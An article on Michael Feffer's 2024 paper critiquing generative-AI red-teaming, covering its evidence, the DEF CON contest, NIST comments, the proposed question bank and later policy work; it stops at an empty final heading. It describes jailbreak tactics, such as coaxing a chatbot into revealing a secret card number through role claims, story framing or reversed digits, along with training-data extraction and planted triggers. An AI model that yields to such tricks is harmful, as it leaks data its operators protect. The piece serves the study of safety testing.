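# Michael Feffer's critique of red-teaming for generative AI

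## Who Michael Feffer is and what AI red-teaming means

Michael Feffer is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how AI systems affect people and how outsiders can judge whether those systems are safe. His best-known work is a 2024 paper on red-teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary and looking for ways to make it fail or cause harm. In that paper, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues argued that companies and governments were offering red-teaming as an answer to nearly every worry about generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or other content), although the people doing the testing did not agree on what red-teaming was.

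Feffer graduated from MIT in 2018 with a bachelor's degree in computer science and a master of engineering degree. His master's thesis was about software that reads facial expressions and adapts to the individual face. He did that work with Rosalind Picard and Ognjen Rudovic in the MIT Media Lab's Affective Computing Group, according to the ACMI Lab, the Carnegie Mellon research group of his later adviser Zachary Lipton. He then spent two and a half years as a software engineer at Mastercard's data and services business.

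In 2021 he began a doctorate in Societal Computing at Carnegie Mellon under Lipton and Hoda Heidari, both co-authors of the red-teaming paper. His other research there has covered fairness in machine learning, musical deepfakes, classroom use of a public database of AI incidents and, in two papers from 2023, whose preferences an AI system should follow. In December 2024 he began an internship in threat analysis at the Software Engineering Institute, a Carnegie Mellon center that operates under a Defense Department contract and has long worked on computer security. Anusha Sinha, the second author of the red-teaming paper, works at the same institute. According to his mid-2025 CV, Feffer expected to finish his doctorate in May 2026.

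### From war games to computer security

Feffer and colleagues cite histories by Micah Zenko and Hussein Abbass that trace the idea behind red-teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religious institutions. The name came later, and by the 1960s the US military was using "red team" for the group that played the Soviet Union in its simulations, while a "blue team" played the United States. The reasoning is that people who have drawn up a plan are bad at seeing how it could go wrong, so someone else should try to make it fail.

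Security professionals borrowed both colors for the red teams that try to get into a building or computer network and the blue teams that try to keep them out, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, a 2023 piece from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Over the following decades, the practice acquired many procedures. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Feffer co-wrote, describes the main ones. The team and the system's owner first agree on rules of engagement. The team works from a threat model, a statement of which harms it is testing for, who might cause them and with what resources. When it finds a flaw, it reports it through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which finders and owners work out together how to fix a problem and when to make it public.

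Red-teaming is easy to confuse with penetration testing, in which hired experts look for vulnerabilities in a given system. A red team starts with the attacker. At a hospital, for example, a penetration tester assigned to the billing server will look for any way into it. A red team might start with a criminal gang that wants to lock up patient records for ransom, ask what such a gang knows and can afford, and conclude that it would ignore the server and phone the help desk pretending to be a doctor. The two can overlap in practice, but they have different starting points, which is what Abbass meant when he wrote of mapping vulnerabilities "from a threat lens."

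An auditor checks a system against a standard and reaches a verdict. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning by Wood and Duggan that red-teaming "is not an audit," because people who think they are being audited may share less about where the weak points are. The same problem arises when a government wants red-team results as evidence that a product is safe, because the people who know most about the product's faults then have a reason to keep quiet about them.

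### What a tester of a chatbot does

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI knew about red-teaming without a military or cybersecurity background, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). In August 2023, the White House co-hosted a public red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Thousands of people signed up to attack eight large language models, the systems that generate a chatbot's text.

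One of the tasks there was to get a model to reveal a fake credit card number. Suppose a company puts such a number in a chatbot's instructions and tells the chatbot to keep it secret. A tester asks for the number in an ordinary chat window, and the chatbot refuses. She then says she is the cardholder and has lost her card. She asks for a short story in which a shop clerk reads a card number aloud. She asks for the digits one at a time, backwards, as a memory exercise. If one of these tricks works, she files the conversation as a finding, and the company can train the model to resist that trick or add a filter that blocks card numbers in its output.

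Anyone who can type can red-team a chatbot, with no programming, by looking for a jailbreak, which is what users call a prompt that gets around the chatbot's restrictions. Finding one proves that the restrictions can be bypassed, but an afternoon of failed attempts doesn't prove much, because the next person may think of a trick that this tester did not.

CSET doubted that such an exercise should be called red-teaming, because typing clever prompts is closer to stress-testing software than to simulating a real attack. It leaves out AI systems that do not take instructions in ordinary language. It also leaves out other things a serious intruder might do, such as stealing the model, corrupting its training data, or extracting private information through a plug-in. Some companies already used the term more broadly. Google's account of its own red-teaming included attempts to copy a model and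 to plant a hidden trigger that changes its behavior, and NVIDIA's included tabletop exercises in which staff talk through an imagined failure. People used "red-teaming" both for testing the model alone (the model level) and for testing it together with the software, data and interface around it (the system level), though the two can reveal quite different problems.

The published research shows the same gap between the old practice and the new one. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity red teams. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported the stages that come first in a cybersecurity exercise, such as agreeing on terms with the owner, scanning the system and analyzing its vulnerabilities. The cybersecurity papers covered more of those stages, but none reported an attack on an AI component. Research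 papers are an imperfect guide to what working teams do, since academics have more reason to write up a new attack than the preparation for it. Still, such a clear split suggests that the two groups use the same term for different work.

Some of the difference comes from the technology. A programmer can often close a security hole in ordinary software with a small change to the code, but many of the best-known weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, and it is often hard to say why a particular failure happened. A red team may therefore report a jailbreak that the developer can make rarer but cannot remove.

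Companies still red-team their AI systems. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft staff defined the work as imitating real attacks on complete systems. They acknowledged that many questions about how to do it were still open and that some skepticism about its results was healthy. In July 2026, Siva Kumar's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* presented Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, a program that brings in universities, independent researchers and regional experts.

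### The definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, on October 30, 2023, less than three months after the DEF CON contest. The order mentions red-teaming eight times. It defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system," often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. According to the order, dedicated teams usually do this work, using adversarial methods to find problems such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or unwanted behavior, limitations of the system, and risks from misuse.

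That covers the leaked card number, a chatbot that insults its users, a model that makes more mistakes in Portuguese than in English, and a model that could help someone build a weapon. A team that tests for one of these learns almost nothing about the others. The pairing of "flaws" with "vulnerabilities" can also confuse people. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, a successful contestant recalled not understanding the difference and having to ask an organizer. Cybersecurity testers look for vulnerabilities, and the contestant could not see how adversarial techniques were supposed to uncover broader flaws.

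Feffer and colleagues listed the questions that the definition leaves open. Which bad behaviors and risks can red-teaming catch, and which should it be responsible for catching? How should organizers set up an exercise so that testers have a good chance of finding these problems? Who takes part besides the developers, and what resources do they get? How do testers record and report what they find, and what happens to the problems afterwards? Is red-teaming enough to establish that a system is safe, and if not, what else is needed?

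Two developers can both truthfully announce that they have red-teamed their models after doing very different work. One might pay a dozen virologists to spend several months trying to get dangerous laboratory advice out of its model, publish a summary, and delay the release until the worst problems are under control. The other might give fifty office workers an hour each with its chatbot, set the transcripts aside, and release the product on schedule. Both would have made a structured effort to find flaws, and a customer or regulator who heard only the announcements could not tell which developer had done more.

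Executive orders often set out a broad term and leave the detail to government agencies. Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, told the Secretary of Commerce and other officials to develop guidelines, including procedures that would let developers of the most powerful general-purpose models carry out red-teaming tests. The order was vague about red-teaming partly because officials still had to work out the detail. But companies and officials were already pointing to red-teaming as a safeguard before anyone had done so. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up in 2023, acknowledged that the definition of the term was unclear. Feffer and colleagues write that red-teaming is either a concrete practice on which a government can build requirements or "a vague practice better suited to rallying than to rule-making."

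### Where "security theater" comes from

Security theater means measures that give an appearance of safety without good evidence that they provide it. The security writer Bruce Schneier popularized the phrase in the early 2000s, and it was applied especially to the airport checks that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Feffer and colleagues took it from that setting, citing a 2014 article in *The Atlantic* about the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at American airports.

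The comparison to airport screening is apt. Officers really do search bags and take things away from people, but the complaint is that their visible effort reassures travelers far more than the evidence for its effect justifies. An AI company can likewise run a sincere exercise, find real problems and fix some of them, and the public can still come away believing something the exercise never tested.

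The paper's criticism is also narrower than its title might suggest. Feffer and colleagues wrote that gestures toward red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk "verge on" security theater. They limited the claim to red-teaming as public documents define it, and allowed that companies might be using it effectively in private. They were willing to keep the term as a loose label for a family of tests, but objected to its use as a catch-all reply to regulators.

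### How the paper came out

Feffer, Sinha, Lipton and Heidari first posted the paper on January 29, 2024, three months after Biden signed the order. Wesley Deng, also of Carnegie Mellon, joined as an author in a later version. They posted revisions on May 15 and August 27, and the final text appeared on October 16 in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

The conference took place in San Jose, California, from October 21 to 23, and the organizers announced at the opening session that the paper had won the best paper award, as AIhub reported in *Congratulations to the winners of the #AIES2024 best paper awards* (2024). The pool of submissions was larger than in any earlier year. The organizers sent 468 submissions out for review and accepted 150, according to Das and Green's *AIES-24 Preface* (2024). The preface also lists Feffer among the 219 members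 of the program committee.

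## The evidence and argument in "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?"

Feffer and colleagues had no access to companies' internal tests, so they relied on public sources. They examined accounts of six red-teaming exercises, surveyed 104 research papers, and reviewed the comments that companies, advocacy groups and private citizens had sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

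### Six public exercises

Five of the six exercises each tested a single company's AI: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, and two generations of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was the 2023 DEF CON contest. The authors found them by searching for reports and news stories, and warned that the six did not reflect the full range of companies' red-teaming. Six is a very small sample, since Microsoft alone had red-teamed more than 100 generative AI products by January 2025, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*.

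Some organizations picked experts in fields such as national security, health care and law. Others used a crowd, either paid workers from an online platform or people attending an event. DeepMind had language models attack its own model, Gopher. The choice of team affected which problems were found. For example, a program that flags offensive replies recognizes only the kinds of offense in its training data.

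Anthropic published the most about its testers, in the study that Feffer and colleagues list under "Claude 1." In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and let them decide what counted as harmful. Each task consisted of five conversations, and workers could finish at least two tasks an hour, which leaves about six minutes per conversation. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per task. Being paid per task gave workers a good reason to repeat whatever had worked before, and Feffer and colleagues noted that some testers kept probing the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A risk that takes an hour of patient work to expose could go untested.

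*Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* reports that crowdsourced red-teamers got 30 to 50 minutes per task. At DEF CON, contestants had 50 minutes in total for 21 challenges, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. More than 2,200 people held 17,469 conversations there, or about eight each, by the organizers' count in Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. By contrast, two of the company accounts mention six to seven months of red-teaming before release. Experts generally faced fewer limits on time and computing power, and some worked on versions of a model without its safety guardrails.

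The organizations published examples of harmful output in only three of the six cases. Anthropic released all 38,961 of its crowdworkers' attacks, while OpenAI and DeepMind gave a selection. OODA Loop reported that the DEF CON organizers later put their conversations online in what they called a "semi-public" dataset. Anthropic withheld its national security testers' findings on Claude 2 because they were too sensitive, which is easy to defend. No organization published its full costs, which is harder to defend. Some reports gave crowdworkers' pay, but none gave the cost of experts. Feffer and colleagues pointed out that cost figures give little help to an attacker and would help a university or charity work out whether it could afford to run such a test.

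All six exercises turned up problematic behavior, and none of them "resulted in a decision not to release the model." The lack of any such decision is much less damning than it sounds, because only the Bing Chat, GPT-4 and Claude 2 exercises clearly tested a product that a company then had to decide whether to launch. Those three were released. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, listed Gopher as "fully closed," meaning that nobody outside the developer could use it. The DEF CON contestants attacked models "currently on the market," as CyberScoop put it, so their developers had already decided to release them. The crowdworkers in the "Claude 1" study talked to twelve research models, in three sizes and four types, rather than to a finished product.

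Public reports are also an unreliable place to look for withheld models, because a company that tests a model, dislikes the results and shelves it may never publish anything. Solaiman noted that outsiders may not even know that a fully closed system exists. Developers also tie system cards, the safety reports they publish about their models, to releases, so some uses of a model inside the company may go unreported, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

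The best defense of the paper is its argument about incentives. Feffer and his co-authors argued that an in-house team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants to ship the product, while outside testers might recommend it but usually have no power to enforce it. That is plausible however many models have been withheld, though three launches are a poor test of it. Developers can slow a release when they are worried, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released GPT-2 in stages over nine months while studying the risks with outside partners.

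Feffer and colleagues' best evidence for red-teaming also comes from the same six cases. Developers had already evaluated all of these models in other ways, such as with automated toxicity scores and standard question sets. In every case, red-teaming revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

### The survey of 104 papers

"Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" surveys papers on red-teaming and jailbreaking found by searching research databases, and sorts them by approach and by type of risk. In manual work, people write prompts and read the replies. Many researchers add AI, which writes test cases or picks out bad answers. Algorithmic search starts from one prompt and keeps changing it until it causes a failure. A targeted attack targets a particular part or weakness of the system, such as its training data or its poor handling of less common languages.

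The authors also coined two terms for the risks. A dissentive risk is one whose definition and seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. A consentive risk is one that people agree is unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private data.

| Approach | Dissentive | Consentive | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Manual with AI help | 23 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
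| Algorithmic search | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Targeted attack | 19 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 69 | 19 | 14 | 2 | 104 |

Researchers also disagreed about the attacker, with some assuming a person who can only type prompts and others someone who can tamper with a model's training. Feffer and colleagues took all this as a sign that nobody had settled what red-teaming was. But some of the variety comes from their search, which included jailbreaking papers because the techniques seemed "similar in spirit," and also counted papers that propose defenses. They went too far in saying that researchers had described all of these approaches as red-teaming. Even so, researchers did use the term loosely, since the papers with "red teaming" in their titles range from crowdworkers chatting with a bot to researchers getting around an image generator's safety filter.

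"Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" also concludes that researchers had put "undue effort" into dissentive risks, but this argument is weaker because the line between dissentive and consentive risks is unclear. The January preprint called the two categories subjective and objective. A blogger who discussed it that March, in a post headed *Research paper*, found the distinction confusing because all the examples of objective risk seemed to need context too. Renaming the categories did not solve this problem. The paper lists phishing material and insecure code as consentive, but a company that trains its staff to spot phishing needs sample emails, and a computer security teacher needs code with holes in it. Yet it counts a request for bomb-making instructions as dissentive, since some people would accept an answer in some contexts. The paper does acknowledge that real risks fall on a spectrum.

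"Undue" is also an odd word for Feffer and his coauthors to use, since they had just written that they did not "ascribe judgments to any category." They may have meant that the balance between kinds of test was wrong, not that any kind was bad in itself. They had a reason to think so, because efforts to suppress disputed content had made some models refuse harmless requests, including one about buying a can of Coke.

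A footnote in "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" explains why so many researchers use the bomb question. Developers say their models must not answer it, so an answer shows that the safeguard is weak, even if the same information is on Wikipedia. A researcher who asks it may care very little about bombs. If the same trick would also get a model to reveal someone's medical records, the researcher's paper is useful for consentive risks too, and the table undercounts work on those risks.

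The survey also covered how developers responded to published attacks. Their public response was mostly muted, and the weaknesses mostly remained. One exception came after researchers got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work and changed its terms of use to forbid it, but only after the paper came out, 90 days after the researchers had told the company.

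### The comments to NIST

After Biden's executive order, NIST asked the public for advice on red-teaming, among other things. Many companies and civil society groups replied that the order had defined red-teaming too vaguely. Google complained that people often used the term "as a catch-all," which was "confusing and potentially counter-productive." The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large companies, asked for global standards. Commenters including OpenAI and Mozilla wanted NIST to separate tests of a model from tests of the whole system. OpenAI said it red-teams ChatGPT again when the interface changes, even if the model hasn't changed.

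The organizations disagreed about outside testers. Google wanted NIST to require or recommend them only "where necessary and technologically feasible." It also thought companies need not publish many of the flaws they find unless users have to act or someone has already exploited the flaws. Intel preferred to begin with technical experts and professional red-teamers and bring in other specialists as needed, to control costs. Mozilla called for independent testing, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wanted teams that represented the people expected to use the system.

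Feffer and colleagues accused many of the technology companies of deflecting their responsibilities. That seems too harsh on one point, since Google also asked for time to fix flaws before anyone reported them, which cybersecurity teams routinely allow. But Google did not explain how anyone should judge whether outside testing was feasible, and a company that makes that judgment itself can always decide that it is not.

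The comments are a rough guide to opinion, because people chose whether to write. Small companies often pitched their products, and many individuals wrote mainly about AI companies using artists' work without consent. The paper also lists the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Federation of Independent Business as government agencies, although both are private business groups. The most useful evidence came from companies that already red-teamed their own models, because they asked NIST for clearer guidance when they could have defended the practice as it was.

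### From thin reports to an approval stamp

Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying a model that the developer says has been red-teamed. The hospital can learn little from that word alone, so it looks for a report, but the report may leave out who the testers were, how long they had and which risks they ignored. If the report does list some failures, the hospital often can't tell whether the developer fixed them, because developers either don't say what they did about the failures or name a remedy without showing that it worked.

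Feffer and colleagues wrote that such gaps could reduce red-teaming to "an approval-stamping process," in which a company cites the exercise as assurance without detailing what it found or fixed. They therefore thought the broadest promises about red-teaming verged on security theater.

"Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" concedes that companies may do better in private. This does not undo its argument, because the public would still have to take a company's word for even a superb secret program. But the same reasoning gives no grounds for calling the private tests bad. Feffer and his coauthors went further in one sentence, writing that the public framing of red-teaming "serves more to assuage regulators" and others than to offer a concrete solution. To support that, they would need examples of officials who dropped a demand because a company had mentioned its red team, and they gave none.

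Variety among these tests is also not a failure in itself, since a search for leaked medical records and a test of whether a model will help with biological weapons ought to involve different people, take different amounts of time and follow different rules on secrecy. Feffer and colleagues could reply that they object to using one name for all these tests when the reports are too thin to tell them apart. That is a good answer, and it makes reporting central to their case, because the shared name would matter much less if every company described its tests properly.

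Later critics have agreed, but they offer little independent confirmation. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* warned in 2025 that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" without a process for turning findings into improvements, but it cited the 2024 paper on the lack of consensus. Sinha and colleagues, including Feffer, also wrote in 2025 that the field lacked formal procedures and responsible disclosure.

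### Red-teaming since 2024

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence on how much the details of an exercise matter in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, which reviews 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks, and testers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. Some teams published their instructions in full, others withheld them to prevent misuse, and some reports mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions at all. Because the review mixes old and new work, it shows that gaps in reporting persist but not whether reporting has improved.

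They then tested whether the missing instructions mattered. They took five real instruction sheets, including the one from Anthropic's crowdworker study, and had an AI model rewrite them into 45 versions that named different harms in more or less detail. Another copy of that model used each version to attack five AI models, in 22,500 attempts overall. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they did not. Defining the harm seemed to lower the success rate, to 15.1 percent from 18.7 percent without a definition. Changing the kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (about 1.31).

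A developer could therefore make the same model look safer by changing the instructions, and a reader who never saw them could not tell. The results for examples and definitions are less certain than the result for the kind of harm, because they come from only five original instruction sheets that also differed in other ways. The attackers were AI models, and people might respond differently to the same wording.

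Outside testers still depend on companies' goodwill. Feffer, Qian and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, got no reply, and left those models out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded developers' written safety policies, gave one policy 10 percent for open-ended testing by third parties. In that policy, the developer praised a "strong network" of red-teamers but did not commit to a process for finding new kinds of risk. It may do more than it promises. DEF CON has moved toward better reporting. According to CSET, the 2024 contest focused on reporting flaws in a single model, and all the participants used the same open-source testing software.

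For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, which brought them closer to the private practice that the 2024 paper could not cover. Eleven described testing that began only after the software was built, and four said that it sometimes came just before release. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team broke into the system behind a weather prediction product, and furious managers ordered them to stop. An expert checked whether a government chatbot would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on an official list. An engineer at an online retailer said that her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry on AI safety, because regulators would go after the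 worst.

Those accounts describe, from inside companies, tests that serve as stamps of approval. However, the interviewers found people through social networks and referrals, and more than half had under a year of experience, so the study cannot show how common such pressure is or whether it exists at OpenAI or Anthropic. One interview also suggests that a test can influence a company when an outside party sets the standard for release. A woman who tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and makeup said that its early results fell short of what Apple required for its App Store, which put a lot of pressure on her employer.

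## The proposed guidance and its reception in policy debates

Feffer and colleagues ended their 2024 paper with a question bank, a list of questions for organizers to answer before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. They also named four things that every report on an exercise should contain. Both proposals respond to the lack of detail they had found in existing reports.

### The question bank, applied to an invented exercise

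A hypothetical pharmacy chain has a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines and looks up their prescriptions. The chain asks twenty employees to attack the chatbot for an afternoon, then announces that it has red-teamed the system. The questions below come from the paper.

Before the exercise, organizers state which version of the model they are testing, with which safety guardrails, at what stage of development and, if the model is already public, on what terms. The pharmacy's staff attacked the March version, but the company switched to a newer model in April, so its announcement describes a product that customers no longer use.

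Organizers then set out the threat model. They may want to illustrate a few weaknesses, look for a broad range of them, or measure the risk of a specific one. If they target a specific weakness, they explain how they chose it, why they prioritized it, and how much risk they would accept. The pharmacy had not decided that a dangerous dose for a child mattered more than a rude word. It told its staff to find "anything bad," and most of them spent the afternoon getting the chatbot to swear.

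The remaining planning questions cover how organizers will judge success, whether anyone could repeat the exercise, and who is on the team. Organizers explain whom they included and left out, and how many testers come from outside. They also describe the testers' expertise and backgrounds, what the testers are likely to overlook, and what the testers stand to gain or lose by taking part. All twenty of the pharmacy's testers work for the company, none is a pharmacist, and several will get a bonus if the chatbot launches on time.

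The questions for the exercise itself cover time, computing power, instructions, access to the model, permitted methods and any automated tools. Organizers also consider whether the testers' resources resemble those of a real adversary. The pharmacy's testers had four hours and a chat window, with no access to the database behind the chatbot. A thief who wanted prescription records could spend weeks and might attack that database directly.

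After the exercise, organizers say what reports they will produce, who may read them, and why they are delaying or withholding anything. They total the time, computing power, money and expert help they used, and compare the results with the criteria they set at the start. They then describe how they will fix the problems and check the fixes, who is responsible for them, and how that person will be held accountable. Suppose the pharmacy's staff found eleven conversations in which the chatbot recommended an unsafe dose. The company blocked the word "child", but nobody tested whether the chatbot still gave unsafe doses when asked about a "toddler". The manager responsible for the fix is also responsible for the launch date.

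A journalist who had all these answers would see that the announcement was true but provided almost no evidence about doses. She still would not know whether eleven bad conversations were too many. Feffer and colleagues ask organizers to set a threshold of acceptable risk but do not suggest one. A company could answer every question honestly, admit that it tested for only an afternoon and set no threshold, and still say that it had used the question bank.

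A single pass mark for every kind of failure would make little sense, because a rate that is tolerable for swearing would be unacceptable for errors in medication doses. Feffer and colleagues presented the question bank as a starting point rather than finished guidelines. They left its evaluation to future work, along with rubrics for grading red-teaming plans.

### What every report should contain

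Under the proposed guidance, a red-teaming report should include at least the resources used, whether the exercise succeeded by the goals and measures set beforehand, how the developer responded to the findings, and any other relevant evaluations of the same system. Feffer and colleagues wanted regulations or best practices to encourage such reports, partly so customers could judge whether a test was relevant to their own use.

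The proposed minimum is short and does not explicitly require a developer to list the failures it found, describe the testers or reproduce their instructions. Elsewhere in the paper, the authors say that reports should identify major risks that a team knowingly left untested, but they do not include this in the minimum.

Feffer's later work suggests that leaving out the instructions was a mistake. In a 2026 study, Feffer, Qian and colleagues call an attack success rate "uninterpretable" without the instructions behind it. They identify thirteen ways in which exercises and their instructions differ, including length, examples, forbidden actions and incentives. A company that fears misuse could withhold the exact text and describe it on those thirteen points.

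The same study had mixed results for targeting a specific vulnerability, which the question bank calls for. The AI attackers succeeded 14.6 percent of the time when the instructions named only physical harm, and 12.5 percent when they named a particular physical harm, such as instructions for making the poison ricin. For psychological harm, the rate rose from 20.7 percent to 22.7 percent, with a dip to 16 percent at the middle level of detail. An organizer who wanted to find as many failures as possible might therefore keep the target vague for physical harm. But the lower rate may only mean that models have stronger safeguards against ricin requests, which a developer worried about ricin needs to know.

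Other researchers have mostly treated the question bank as a reference. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) summarizes it and offers its own threat model and catalog of attacks as answers to some of the questions. Ren and colleagues cite the 2024 paper when they call for clear goals, practical threat models and definite follow-up. Neither work reports a real exercise whose organizers filled in the bank, so neither shows whether using it improves tests.

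Feffer has also taught red-teaming in person. *DAMAGeR* (Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini, 2025) describes a half-day tutorial planned for NAACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference, with three rounds of live attacks on chatbots. Pairs would begin with no restrictions, then target a specific risk, and then join larger groups. The last half hour was for problems that red-teaming cannot address. The presenters listed an earlier run at the AAAI conference in 2025 and put the 2024 paper on the reading list.

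### Borrowing from cybersecurity

By September 2025 Feffer had co-written a more definite proposal with Sinha and others. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues that AI red-teaming should become a branch of cybersecurity red-teaming, which already has procedures for many of the issues the question bank raises.

Rules of engagement would have settled whether testers at the imaginary pharmacy could attack the prescription database. Sinha and colleagues say the host organization should give legal protection to testers who act in good faith and let them publish after a grace period, while the red team should stay within the agreed limits and report its findings responsibly.

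The team then practices adversary emulation, which means copying the goals, resources and habits of a particular kind of attacker, based on evidence about what such attackers do. Sinha and colleagues think AI red teams often skip this step. For instance, a team may work hard to get a chatbot to reveal something anyone could find with a web search.

Coordinated disclosure can matter to more than one developer. After OpenAI had responded to the attack that made ChatGPT reveal training data, Google released models with the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues suggest better coordination could have prevented this. The 2024 question bank has a gap here, since it concentrates on the organization running the exercise and has no question about warning other developers.

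Many AI flaws have no patch. Researchers have studied images that fool image-recognition systems for more than a decade and have made little progress in stopping them. Cybersecurity has a few similar problems. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is insecure but too entrenched to replace. Engineers block the attacks they know about, make new ones harder to carry out, and add more layers of defense.

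Sinha and colleagues want AI developers to do the same and to design systems that stay safe when the model fails. The pharmacy, for example, could restrict its chatbot to the logged-in customer's records. A prompt might still fool the chatbot, but it would not expose anyone else's prescriptions.

Some researchers think AI needs its own institutions, such as bug bounties, which pay people who report problems, and centers for disclosing AI flaws. They worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through AI or ordinary software. They add that a system can be unsafe even when each of its components is safe, and that good controls can secure a system that has insecure parts.

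That reply is convincing about thieves and spies, but much less so about harms that involve no attacker, such as when a parent asks a pharmacy's chatbot an honest question and gets a dangerous answer. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that cybersecurity has mainly dealt with harm to organizations, and they advise teams to bring in psychologists, virologists or other experts when the risks are wider. A cybersecurity team with the right experts might handle those cases well, but the experts would be supplying what cybersecurity lacks.

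### The Carnegie Mellon meeting and other policy bodies

Feffer's co-authors took the critique to policymakers almost immediately. In February 2024, Carnegie Mellon held a meeting to support NIST's work on red-teaming guidelines. Elham Tabassi of NIST spoke, and the panelists included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Heidari presented the findings from the six public exercises and a set of draft criteria, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024).

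The criteria closely match the published question bank but add three useful points. Heidari asked whether testers were examining the model alone or the wider system, who could verify the reports, and whether a blue team would follow up with fixes. The panelists also wanted more testing of whole systems, and policy experts suggested creating an organization to collect reports of AI problems, modeled on computer security emergency response teams. The meeting is good evidence that the group presented its ideas to NIST, but not that NIST adopted them.

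Georgetown's CSET came to similar conclusions after a workshop in December 2024, warning that people often mistake red-teaming for a guarantee of safety (CSET, 2025). It also suggested measurements, which the question bank lacks. Testers could attack a copy of the model without guardrails and compare the results, or measure how much they had to change a prompt to get past the guardrails on different versions. The 2024 DEF CON contest had already tried a stricter standard. According to CSET (2024), the contest's organizers counted a flaw only if the model significantly violated its published description, and contestants had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad output.

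CSET still treated prompt-based testing and cybersecurity red-teaming as separate activities. This is in some tension with *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, although one team could employ people who do each.

Data & Society, a research institute in New York, was more concerned with who makes the decisions. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and on observations at three public events. They asked who gets to define bad behavior by a model, and whether testers treat the public as people to protect or as a resource to use. They wanted people to have a say well before a finished system is tested. The question bank covers who joins the team but largely leaves the choice of threat to the organizers. At the pharmacy, parents and caregivers could have named the mistakes they feared before anyone wrote the software.

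Spring and Bawa of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, placed the practice in *AI Red Teaming* within the testing, evaluation, verification and validation that engineers have applied to software for more than forty years. They pointed to the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. The fault appeared only when operations happened in the wrong order. Such faults, like many AI failures, are often hard to reproduce. They thought AI required some adaptation of existing methods but not a drastically different approach.

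The comparison is more helpful for doses than for hate speech, because engineers can usually say what the right dose was, while people disagree about what the software should have done with hate speech. Spring and Bawa also define AI red-teaming as third-party evaluation, which would rule out the pharmacy's exercise and many of the tests that AI companies run themselves.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found no clear consensus on how to conduct red-teaming or what should follow from it. Its *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) advised companies to define the harm, choose measurements and keep open the option of stopping a launch. But Ofcom saw an advantage in the loose structure that worried Feffer and colleagues, since even a small company can afford some version of red-teaming. It also noted that companies cannot directly test whether their models will produce child sexual abuse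 material, because making such material is a crime in Britain.

Outside government, Lee proposed in *No Safety Without Standards* (2024) that developers send their results and fixes to a central body, which would compare models and decide what to disclose. Without such a duty, reports can go unpublished. In *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant in a fall 2024 exercise wrote that this happened to the team's report on the weaknesses it had exploited.

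These similarities are weak evidence of influence. Neither CSET's 2025 post nor Spring and Bawa's mentions Feffer's paper, and people looking at the same few exercises could easily have noticed the same problems. Data & Society knew of the paper, which it listed among the resources for its discussion of the report, but the listing does not show that the paper changed anyone's mind.

### What governments now require

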